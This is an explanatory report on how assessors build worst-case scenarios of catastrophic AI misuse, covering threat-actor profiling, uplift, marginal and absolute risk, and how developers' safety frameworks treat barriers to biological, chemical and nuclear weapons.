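# Worst-case assessment of AI misuse when capability and materials are assumed to be available together

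## What it means to assume capability and materials together

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when a person or group uses an AI system to help cause harm on a very large scale. Assessors worry most about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models test them for such uses before release, and the results can change how they release a model. In 2025, several developers released new systems with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the systems would help novices develop weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts.

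Testing a model shows what help it can give, but not whether the people who might ask for that help also have a laboratory, equipment and substances. Assessors often fill this gap with the joint-availability assumption, writing a scenario in which the attacker has the know-how and the physical inputs at the same time. "Capability" covers the knowledge and skill that a harmful act needs, whether they come from a person, an AI system or both together. "Materials" covers substances, equipment and premises. A cyberattack needs few of these, so the counterpart is access to the target's systems.

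### The five parts of a misuse event

For a misuse event to happen, an actor has to decide to try, have both the capability and the materials, and carry out the work successfully without being discovered. The consequences depend on the hazard, the place and time, and how well doctors and authorities respond.

Researchers divide this sequence differently, though most separate know-how from physical means. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, splits the path to deliberate biological harm into a planning phase, which covers forming the idea and gathering information, and a physical phase, whose separate steps are acquiring materials, handling them, release and possible spread. Batalis warns that real projects return to earlier steps and repeat them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists six attributes of an attacker: technical sophistication,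 prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Equipment and materials fall under infrastructure, so a group can score high on knowledge and low on means. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models risk using how often attackers start a given sequence of events, the probability that the sequence completes, and the resulting harm.

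| Part | What an assessor needs to know | Under the joint-availability assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | How many people or groups would try, and how often | Open |
| Capability | Whether they have the knowledge and skill | Fixed as present |
| Materials | Whether they have the physical inputs | Fixed as present |
| Execution | Whether the attempt works and goes undetected | Open |
| Consequences | How much harm follows | Open |

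A writer can easily assume more than capability and materials without noticing. If a well-equipped expert in a scenario also makes the attempt, evades the police and meets no effective public-health response, the writer has made assumptions about the actor, the execution and most of the consequences, leaving only the size of the damage to estimate.

### Severity, conditional likelihood and overall likelihood

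Severity is how bad the event would be if it happened. Conditional likelihood is how likely the event is given that an actor has both capability and materials. Overall likelihood is how likely the event is in a given period, such as a year, taking into account everyone who might try and everything that might stop them.

If a thief had the alarm code to a house (knowledge) and a copy of the front-door key (a physical input), they could carry off everything of value and would probably get away with it. The loss would ruin the owner. It would be just as severe, and about as likely once a thief had both the code and the key, whether the owner had never lent anyone a key or took new paying guests every weekend. The owner who takes guests has far more reason to change the locks, but that difference doesn't appear in a description of the loss.

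Estimates for a biological attack show how far apart the quantities can lie. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled an epidemic that an individual or a very small group causes on purpose. For a baseline without the AI capabilities of concern, the central estimates were:

- 2.5 million deaths if an attack "takes off" into an epidemic (90% interval: 0.1 to 10 million);
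- a 20% chance that an attack takes off (10% to 40%);
- a 0.15% chance per year of such an epidemic (0.02% to 1.4%).

The 20% figure assumes that an attack has already been made. The conditional likelihood defined above assumes only that an actor has capability and materials, so it must be lower. The gap between 20% and 0.15% largely reflects how unlikely anyone is to make such an attack. Righetti estimated that some 89,000 people could already engineer such a virus, but that even in the most highly trained group only about 0.3 in a million would try in a given year. These estimates are judgements with wide intervals, because there is almost no historical record to draw on. Even so, a reader who knew only the death toll could not have guessed the annual probability to within a factor of a hundred.

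The *Risk Report* (2026) from the AI developer Anthropic discusses the potential magnitude of each threat's impact and its likelihood under separate headings. For known chemical and biological weapons, the discussion of magnitude cites pandemic losses in the trillions of dollars. This does not conflict with the company's rating of its models' contribution to catastrophic risk in this category, which was "very low but not negligible" as of February 2026.

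### Why assessors make the assumption, and what it costs

A developer can test its own model but has no comparable way to find out who holds which equipment and substances. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also acknowledges that governments know more than the developer does about what hostile groups intend. Trials with human volunteers do not supply the missing information about materials. The developer of Beam, an open-weight model, ran a small trial of how far the model helps a novice plan a biological attack, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists access to materials and equipment among the things the trial did not capture. An assessor who writes "suppose the actor has the materials" at least turns this omission into a stated premise that others can check.

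Another reason to assume both is that people go on using a model for years after it is assessed, and an assessment that relies on a material barrier holds only while that barrier lasts. Anthropic argues that cheaper and more standardised laboratory supplies may already have lowered material barriers that used to act as a "passive" defence against biological attack.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a change of this kind by tightening its filters or withdrawing the model, but it cannot do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that releasing a model's weights is irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. They conclude that assessors should consider the greatest capability a well-resourced user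 could get from the weights by modifying them, and should treat an open model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Their argument is about capability, but it also applies to materials, because the model will remain in circulation whatever happens to the supply of materials after release. The framework also makes the threshold depend on how resilient society is at the time of release, so present conditions still matter to the assessment.

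For these reasons, assuming that capability and materials are available together is conservative, chosen so that any error overstates the risk. Many people would rather overstate the risk than understate it when the possible loss is a pandemic and the evidence is thin.

A scenario that assumes both capability and materials may describe an actor who does not exist. It tends to combine a novice's need for help with a professional's equipment, but people who need an AI system to explain the basics usually have no laboratory, and those with a well-stocked one usually have the training to use it. There are exceptions, such as an employee of a good laboratory who trained in an unrelated field. An assessor who makes this assumption can skip the empirical question of how many exceptions there are.

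The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts argue novices still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk, and recommended analysis of the whole chain of development and deployment. Its finding about the models is dated because it rests on systems from 2024 and earlier, but its recommendation still applies because a stronger model changes only one link of the chain, and the others still need to be examined.

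An assessment that assumes materials are available cannot show how much licensing and order screening help, because these measures work by keeping materials away from people who should not have them. It also cannot show that materials are harder to obtain for some weapons than for others. Developers disagree about which barriers should count. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) leaves both biological and nuclear weapons out of its threat model because equipment and components are hard to obtain, while Anthropic treats biological weapons as a priority and sets nuclear and radiological weapons aside as more limited by materials.

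### Uplift, marginal risk and absolute risk

So far, the capability in the scenario could have come from any source. To draw a conclusion about AI, an assessor has to ask what the AI system added.

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success due to an AI system. Nobody can measure that chance directly for a weapon, so researchers measure a proxy. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic later reported that the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average and the internet-only group 25%, a ratio of about 2.5, and that all participants still ran into critical failures. The ratio compares scores for written plans, so it does not mean that an attack becomes 2.5 times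 as likely to succeed. Someone can write a high-scoring plan without having the means to carry it out.

Righetti modelled how uplift in a skill could change the overall likelihood of an epidemic. In one scenario, AI systems enable a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also help attackers plan their operations. Righetti estimated that this would raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1% (0.15% to 13%), adding some 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject-matter experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. The scenario leaves the deaths per epidemic and the 20% chance of one taking off unchanged, so AI makes epidemics more frequent but not more severe.

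Uplift also depends on whom the system helps. An expert who already had the skill and materials was dangerous before AI, and AI may only save them time. The actor who matters most in a joint-availability scenario can get the materials but gains the capability only through AI. Experts disagree about whether AI mainly makes trained people more efficient or makes novices dangerous.

Marginal risk is the risk that one system adds to the risk that already exists. The idea entered the debate on open models through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which compared open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. The size of the marginal risk depends on what the system is compared with. Anthropic uses "marginal" to mean risk beyond what other developers' systems pose. The trial of Beam compared it with Kimi K3, an existing model. A system can therefore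 show large uplift over the internet and almost no marginal risk, because a rival product already gives the same help. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that credible baselines are hard to set because of uncertain biological data and the role of unwritten laboratory skill.

Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for the risk that would exist across the industry if all developers had models and practices like its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) separates the baseline harm without AI from the harm that AI adds, so an assessor can get both the total harm and the added harm from the same risk model.

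Decisions based on marginal risk alone can let total risk build up gradually. If each of ten successive releases is barely more helpful to an attacker than the last, every one will pass, yet the tenth may still leave the world much less safe than it was before the first. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends that companies or regulators set a stable level of tolerable risk before they start comparing increments. A joint-availability scenario, run once, describes only what an equipped actor could do with the system. To learn what the system adds, an assessor has to run the scenario again with the same actor and materials, but with only the tools that were available before the system.

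A worst-case scenario that assumes both capability and materials is useful only to the extent that it gives an upper bound, a value the true risk does not exceed as long as the premises hold. Readers need to know whether it bounds severity, conditional likelihood or overall likelihood, and what evidence about the model, or about the people and materials around it, would lower the bound.

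## Writing the worst-case scenario

Before anyone tests a model, an assessor has to decide who the attacker is and what they have. The scenario "A malicious actor with access to materials uses an AI system to cause mass casualties" leaves both largely undefined. The actor could be a student or a government laboratory, and a model that helps the student a great deal might not help the laboratory at all.

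The assessor has seven things to fix:

- the actor;
- the actor's access to AI models;
- the category of materials the actor already holds;
- the place;
- the time available;
- the outcome that counts as the harm;
- the point at which to stop adding misfortune.

### The actor

Developers often describe the actor vaguely. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reviewed the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, Amazon's policy referred only to "a non-subject matter expert". For cyberattacks, the start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others, including Cohere and Nvidia, did not describe an actor. Labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" appeared without definitions.

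Zhang's alternative is to give the actor a tier on each of six attributes.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | 1: prompts existing services; 2: runs their own copy of a model; 3: builds tools and workflows around models; 4: alters a model's parameters; 5: goes beyond what the field thought possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | 1: none; 2: knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; 3: some specific expertise, can plan an approach; 4: works and solves problems independently; 5: intuitive mastery |
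| Organisational capacity | 1: one to four people who do everything; 2: up to 12 with an informal leader; 3: up to 30 with defined roles; 4: up to 100 under central command; 5: a larger institution |
| Operational infrastructure | 1: publicly available resources; 2: restricted or institutional access; 3: purpose-built facilities under the actor's own control; 4: large-scale, sustained facilities |
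| Financial capacity | 1: under $1,000; 2: up to $50,000; 3: up to $1 million; 4: up to $10 million; 5: more |
| Time horizon | 1: under a day; 2: up to a week; 3: up to a month; 4: up to six months; 5: longer |

Anyone who designs an evaluation makes assumptions about the actor by choosing how expert the volunteers are, how long they get and which tools they may use. If each laboratory makes these choices privately, two of them can appear to measure the same risk while measuring different things. Zhang therefore wants developers to commit to a profile of the actor before they design the tests, much as researchers in medicine and economics publish an analysis plan before they see their data. This would make it harder for developers to change the definition of "novice" after seeing that novices did well.

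The choice of actor changes which test is worth running. One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory, and has little money but several months. This person already knows the biology, so testing the model on biology would show little about the danger it adds. Zhang suggests recruiting participants with a doctorate or similar experience and testing whether the model helps them plan.

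Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, draw a similar contrast between a state and a small cell of extremists. A state already knows a lot and would ask a model detailed questions about new techniques, whereas the cell would ask basic ones. They argue that assessors should not neglect the cell, because low-skilled actors are more likely to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from a model's help, and can still do substantial harm.

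A sentence justifying each assigned tier would expose mismatches between the tier and the description. Zhang, for example, says that the graduate researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, which fits the first tier of technical sophistication, but assigns the second, which is for people who run their own models. Evaluators who worked from the tier alone would give their participants more skill with AI than the description allows.

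### Access, materials, place, time and outcome

Model access covers which models the actor can use, whether the safeguards are on, and how much the actor can use the models. If the safeguards are on, the result depends on both the model's capability and how well its developer controls it. Turning them off measures capability alone and will usually give a higher result. The amount of use matters because, as Zhang reports, the UK AI Security Institute found that models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when testers let them generate more text. The assessor should also decide how many wrong answers the actor can cope with. A model that is right once in a hundred tries may help an expert who can recognise the right answer, but it could easily mislead a beginner.

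For materials, it is enough to name a category, such as a restricted substance or specialised equipment, and say whether the actor has everything else the act needs. The infrastructure attribute is too coarse for this. Its second tier groups regulated materials with university laboratories and administrator rights on computer systems, so an actor in that tier might have one of these or all of them. The attribute does separate what actors already hold from what they could buy, which falls under financial capacity.

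An actor who starts with more material is more likely to succeed, but has less work left for an AI system to help with. Someone who starts with a nearly finished weapon is very dangerous, but an AI system can add little to that danger. An assessor who assumes the actor has too much material can therefore overstate the conditional likelihood of success and understate the uplift in the same scenario.

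A scenario's location affects how many people an attack would reach and how well police and hospitals would respond. It also affects co-location, which means that the same actor has access to both the capability and the materials in the same place and period, and in usable form. If the skilled person lives in one country and the material is in another, the writer has to explain how the two come together. The method document for the UK's classified National Security Risk Assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, allows a scenario to name a city but warns that likelihood and impact may differ in another.

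The scenario should specify how long the actor works on the attack and how long the assessment is supposed to hold. American terrorism cases give some guidance on the actor's timeline. In the 272 cases with usable dates that Zhang cites, about 5% of the plots took less than a day to plan, and 98% ended within three years. More time lets an actor recover from failures, but it also gives other people longer to notice. The assessment period can depend on the type of risk. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials assess malicious risks over two years and all others over five, because malicious threats can change much faster.

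The scenario should set a threshold for the outcome, such as "any release" or "a thousand deaths". The first is much easier to reach and so more likely, while the second is a worse event. A writer who combines the likelihood of the first with the death toll of the second describes neither. The threshold should also suit the actor. Ackerman and colleagues place most of the danger from a small cell in its acquiring and using any agent at all, and most of the danger from a state in industrial-scale production or new agents.

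Specifying these fields does not require much detail. UK officials set a risk aside if its description is so specific that they cannot complete parts of the assessment. Detail can also be dangerous in AI misuse scenarios, because naming substances and methods could help an attacker.

### What older planning tools take as given

Governments had to write worst-case scenarios long before they worried about AI. The UK government uses a reasonable worst case, which it defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) explains that officials draft the scenario first, then separately estimate its likelihood and impact. They assume what form the event would take, but not that it will happen.

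To enter the national assessment, a scenario generally needs evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. An attack can instead qualify through credible evidence that potential perpetrators have the intent and capability to carry out that type of attack, and that the country is vulnerable to it. "Capability" here must include the physical means as well as the skill. The rule therefore requires evidence of a capability that is assumed without evidence under joint availability.

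The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) criticised how planners had used worst-case scenarios. They had relied on a single pandemic scenario, influenza, with up to 820,000 deaths in the 2019 version. For other emerging diseases, they assumed an outbreak on the scale of SARS, with 200 deaths. Nobody had assessed a coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza, although the SARS and MERS outbreaks had made one foreseeable. The Inquiry called this omission a fundamental error.

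The two scenarios also made different assumptions about the response. The influenza scenario left out all countermeasures, while the other assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. At least part of the gap between 820,000 and 200 deaths may reflect these assumptions rather than how dangerous the diseases were. The Inquiry found that the assessments did not always state such assumptions. Death estimates for two AI misuse scenarios could differ for the same reason if one assumed a working health service and the other assumed none. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry in the UK register, does state its assumption that, for certain contamination events, measures are in place to reduce deaths and limit the spread of hazardous material.

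The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios. Katharine Hammond, who had run the government secretariat responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that her office did not realistically have the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. An AI developer also has limited staff, but it can reduce the work by writing one full scenario and then varying a single field at a time.

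American officials use a different tool, the material threat assessment, to help decide which medicines and vaccines to buy in case of an attack. According to *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, a US government account of the process, the department takes the agents that rank highest in a separate terrorism risk assessment and models a "highly plausible" attack with each. The model covers acquisition, production, dissemination and weather, and estimates how many people would be exposed and at what levels. Health officials then work out the medical consequences. In 2011 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, similarly wrote that the terrorism risk assessment compares the relative risks of different agents, while the material threat assessment estimates exposures in plausible, high-consequence scenarios.

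Neither account lists the probability of an attack among the material threat assessment's results. The assessment assumes a plausible attack and estimates how many people it would reach. This is useful for deciding how much medicine to stock, but not for judging whether an attack is becoming more likely. Unlike a scenario that simply assumes capability and materials are available together, the assessment models how the attackers get and make the agent.

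Nuclear security regulators use a design-basis threat, which describes the adversaries a site's protection must be able to defeat, including their numbers, training, weapons and possible help from insiders. Regulators assume that such adversaries will attack, then examine whether the defences hold. This is the closest of the three to the joint-availability assumption, because it grants the attacker a fixed set of means and leaves the result of the attack open. It is not necessarily a worst case, though. Where a private company runs the site, the limit partly reflects what a government can reasonably expect that company to withstand, and the state remains responsible for stronger attackers.

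### Where to stop adding misfortune

A writer can always make a scenario worse by adding misfortunes, such as a hospital strike, unusual weather and broken detection equipment on the day of the attack. If these three are unrelated and each has a 1 in 10 chance, including all of them makes the scenario a thousand times less likely. They also make it more alarming, so a reader may not notice how much less likely it has become.

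UK officials distinguish linked risks, which share a cause or cause one another, from compound risks, which make each other worse without a common cause. An assessor of AI misuse can use this distinction to decide what to include in the scenario. Crowded hospitals belong in it if the attack itself fills them, while an unrelated labour strike can go into a separate variant. The writer should not drop linked consequences for simplicity, because another of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's criticisms was that planners had paid too little attention to how one emergency sets off the next.

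If a scenario also assumes that the attacker is lucky, for example that every step works the first time and no colleague or neighbour becomes suspicious, the writer needs separate evidence for those assumptions.

### Could one actor have all of this?

The six attributes give 12,500 possible combinations of tiers, and Zhang allows all of them. This helps an assessor describe unusual people, but many of the combinations don't match any real person.

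Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a related problem in quantitative estimates. They break an attack into steps and ask experts to estimate the chance of success at each. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but each expert may imagine a different way of carrying out the step, so the combined estimate may not represent any coherent real-world scenario.

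Suppose an attack requires technical work, large-scale production and secrecy. In this invented example, a state programme's chances of managing these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a lone novice's are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. If the steps are independent, the state's overall chance is 0.081 and the novice's is 0.009. Experts who picture the state for the first two steps and the novice for the third will multiply three 0.9s and get about 0.73, nine times the state's chance. Experts who picture whichever actor is weaker at each step will get 0.001, which is lower than either actor's chance. Mixing actors can therefore understate the risk as well as overstate it.

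The coherence test is to ask whether one actor could have every attribute on the list, and to write a sentence on how they came by each. Take this scenario:

*An amateur with no scientific training, working alone and known to nobody, holds a state's stockpile of a chemical weapon.*

The scenario gives one actor an amateur's lack of skill, the secrecy of working alone and a large stockpile. Each of these is true of some actors, but they cannot all be true of the same one. A stockpile of that size needs guards, technicians and storage, so many people know about it, and some of them have the skill that the amateur lacks. The amateur can keep a secret only because nobody else is involved. On Zhang's scale, this actor is in the lowest tier for knowledge and organisation and the highest for infrastructure.

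To repair the scenario, the assessor keeps the attribute that matters most to the decision and changes the others to fit. There are at least three ways to do it:

- Keep the amateur and the secrecy. The materials shrink to what one person could plausibly hold, and the outcome shrinks with them.
- Keep the stockpile. The actor becomes a state programme with specialists and a budget, many people know of it, and the test is whether AI helps experts.
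- Make the actor a junior employee of the programme, with little skill, access to a small part of the stock, and colleagues who may notice.

A developer deciding whether to offer a model to the public would probably learn most from the first or the third. The second matters more to a government worried about other governments.

An odd combination can still be possible. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme, according to the figure Zhang uses. Before that year, a reviewer might well have rejected a scenario in which a sect had a weapons budget close to a state's. Passing the test shows only that such an actor could exist. Estimating how many there are requires evidence about real people.

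Someone other than the writer should apply the test, and an assessor could check whether that reviewer is paying attention by planting an attribute that does not fit. Murray and colleagues did this kind of check with a cyberattack model, altering three of its twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them before sending it to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three, though this was one reviewer in one field.

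### A running example

The following scenario is fictional. It leaves the restricted input unnamed because the method does not depend on what it is.

| Field | Choice |
|---|---|
| Actor | Two people with undergraduate science degrees, no specialist experience and savings of less than $50,000 |
| Model access | A capable model without safeguards, which they run themselves but did not modify |
| Materials | Enough of one restricted input; everything else the act needs is on open sale |
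| Place | A mid-sized city with a working police force and health service |
| Time | Six months of work, in an assessment that holds for two years |
| Outcome | One attack that causes mass casualties |
| Stopping point | No further luck for the team and no unrelated misfortune for the city |

On Zhang's scale, the team is in the second tier for technical sophistication, domain knowledge, infrastructure and money, the first for organisation and the fourth for time. The team resembles the "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's policy. Its budget is realistic for terrorism in general. Zhang set the tiers using a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000.

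Most of the attributes fit together easily. Two friends from university could have this training and these savings, and running a model that someone else has modified takes far less skill than modifying one. The team's access to the restricted input is harder to explain, because people who work with such inputs usually have more training than this team. The scenario is coherent if one of the two has a non-technical job at a licensed site, which gives them access to the input without the skill to use it. If that person were a senior scientist instead, the writer would also have to raise the team's domain knowledge, and the model would add less.

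The team may still fail under the joint-availability assumption. The work may be too difficult for them even with the model's help, an employer may notice something, or a doctor may recognise the first cases early.

The comparison run without the AI system uses the same two people, the same input and the same six months. Other variants might give the team graduate training or cut the time to one month. The assessor should write down all the variants before testing starts, along with the number of deaths that counts as "mass casualties".

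## Deciding which barriers to assume away

The two science graduates in the running example already hold a restricted input, so the assessor has assumed away the licensing that normally keeps it from people like them. An access constraint is anything that keeps an actor from obtaining materials or an unrestricted AI model, such as licensing, order screening, vetting or cost.

Developers make the same kind of choice for whole classes of weapon, often in a few sentences of a safety policy. A developer that believes the materials for a weapon are hard to get can:

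- leave the weapon out of the assessment;
- assess it, but lower the rating because of the barrier;
- rate the model on capability and keep the barrier out of the rating;
- estimate every stage of an attack, including getting the materials.

The choice affects which tests the developer runs and how much protection it gives a model.

### Leaving nuclear and radiological weapons out

Anthropic used to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as one category. In February 2026 it narrowed its analysis to chemical and biological weapons "for the time being", reasoning that knowledge can speed up their development much more, whereas limited access to materials does more to slow the development of radiological and nuclear weapons.

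Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. The actor almost certainly cannot get the materials for a nuclear or radiological attack.
2. An AI system does not make them much easier to get.
3. Both will stay true for as long as people use the model.

Extra knowledge adds little risk when materials are hard to get and the AI system does not help actors get them. Suppose a system raises an actor's chance of having the know-how from 0.1 to 0.5 for both a biological and a nuclear weapon. Suppose also that the chance of having the materials is 0.3 for the biological weapon and 0.001 for the nuclear one, and that know-how and materials are independent. The chance of having both then rises by 0.12 for the biological weapon and by 0.0004 for the nuclear one, a 300-fold difference. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer with limited staff might start with biology.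 However, if the system also raised the chance of getting nuclear materials from 0.001 to 0.002, the nuclear risk would double, and a developer would struggle to detect such a small change in access to materials.

Biological weapons also differ from the others in that an epidemic spreads by itself, so its size depends much less on how much material the attacker started with. Anthropic keeps chemical weapons in its assessment but gives them lower priority, because it thinks a chemical catastrophe would probably require many smaller attacks, and the authorities could notice the early ones.

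The first premise depends on who the actor is. A small group cannot easily get fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, but a state weapons programme may already have it and lack only some of the know-how. Anthropic's assessment of novel chemical and biological weapons concerns moderately well-resourced programmes, and the company cites evidence that secret ones exist. An assessor who includes such programmes when assessing biological weapons needs a separate reason to exclude them when assessing nuclear weapons. Anthropic is working with the US Department of Energy to check how it models nuclear risk.

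The premise also covers both nuclear and radiological weapons. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so the difficulty of getting fissile material does not rule it out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's main safety policy, now lists nuclear and radiological capability as a "research category", for risks that do not yet meet all five of OpenAI's criteria for regular testing. To meet them, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI cited physical barriers such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment. On measurement, it said that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

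To the extent that OpenAI set nuclear weapons aside because it could not measure the risk, the decision is not evidence that the risk is small, since a private company may be unable to measure even a large risk. OpenAI still builds safeguards against requests for help with nuclear weapons and tests whether its models refuse them.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets new legal requirements. It lists all four kinds of weapon as a systemic risk and repeats the passage on physical barriers. Its risk scale for these weapons has three tiers, but the upper two mention only biological and chemical threats, so the scale does not describe any nuclear capability that would move a model up a tier. This may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported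 in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, mainly because of developments in cyber capability.

Developers differ in which weapons their policies cover. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not radiological or nuclear weapons. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described an emerging consensus that developers' policies should cover all four kinds of weapon.

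### Lowering the rating

A developer can also keep a weapon in the assessment and count the barriers when rating the risk. OpenAI did something like this in 2024 with o1, which its tests showed could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, OpenAI still rated the early versions as "limited risk", partly because making such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models could not replace. Those skills are a matter of capability rather than materials, but the reasoning is the same. The developer lowers the rating because an attacker who gets help from the model still lacks something else they need.

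Policies that focus on outcomes allow this approach. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes an earlier Meta policy as focusing on potential catastrophic outcomes. Because an attack requires materials as well as knowledge, an assessor judging whether a model would lead to an attack could reasonably consider materials.

The reason to lower a model's rating when a barrier exists is that people read ratings as statements about risk, and excellent instructions are of little use to someone without a laboratory. But a weak model with no barrier around it and a strong model behind a good barrier can then both be rated "medium", and readers can't tell from the rating that the second depends on its barrier. If that barrier later fails, the strong model becomes much more dangerous.

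Outsiders also struggle to check how far a barrier should lower a rating if the developer has not said how much risk it accepts. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A developer with such a policy could give a barrier whatever weight produced a convenient result. Publishing one rating with the barrier and one without it would make this easier to spot.

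### Setting thresholds on capability

AI developers usually set thresholds on capability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed such thresholds as a common element.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices enough help, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered, to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards.

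Neither definition depends on how many people can get materials. But a novice cannot create a biological threat without materials, however good the instructions are, so OpenAI's wording of the High threshold assumes that capability and materials are available together.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) gives the reasons for this approach. OpenAI wrote that the need for access to laboratories and sensitive materials is still a barrier, but that such barriers "are not absolute". It also considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection is enough. It acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and cannot definitively predict real misuse.

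Information may not be enough for an attack, because the attacker would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges this objection to its own threshold. The Forum still kept the threshold. It recommended using it mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or more safeguards, and considering it alongside other biosafety thresholds.

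This answers the objection as long as people treat the crossing of a threshold as a trigger for action, not as a finding that an attack has become likely. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, only because it could not rule this out. It then assumes both that the novice has the materials and that the model has the capability. These conservative assumptions may be sensible, but a newspaper reader who learns that a model has reached the "High" level for biological weapons is unlikely to know about either.

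Capability thresholds can also hide differences between weapons. OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for its whole biological and chemical category because biological threats could be more severe. Readers therefore learn little about chemical weapons from the results.

### Analysing the whole chain

Aidan Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that assessors focused on too small a part of the problem. They wrote that an attacker has to form an intention, turn an idea into biological data, turn the data into a living agent, grow and test the agent, and release it. Studies of language models had examined information and planning, which come early. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that connected the information a model provides to the later stages. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world had both the skills and the access to materials. They concluded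 from this that an attack may remain unlikely even if a model makes information much easier to find.

Analyzing the whole chain does not always make a risk look smaller. Peppin and colleagues adapted a table from the US National Academies that compares five kinds of work with pathogens. The table rates the overall barrier as medium for three and high for two, and the material needs range from basic laboratory equipment to large, well-funded teams. An assessor who assumed that every biological attacker had the necessary materials would ignore a substantial barrier in some cases and a modest one in others, and would not know which cases were which.

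Peppin and colleagues called biological harm from AI a future risk rather than an immediate one, and warned that it would be irresponsible to dismiss it. They based their assessment of the models of the time on four studies. Three compared a model with the internet, and none of those three showed a statistically significant benefit to the people using the model.

Developers have since reported much stronger results. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its 2025 model Claude Opus 4 needed enhanced safeguards. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte tested the model over three days and found that it substantially increased risk in parts of the path to a biological weapon, but also made critical errors that would stop many actors from succeeding. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology test that includes images, compared with 22% for human experts. OpenAI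 wrote in June 2025 that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology.

The newer results do not settle what happens later in the chain, though. Anthropic finds it hard to say how much its models would help someone through a complex project lasting months. It does not know how skilled the attacker would be, and experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge (the ability to turn theory into practice) matters.

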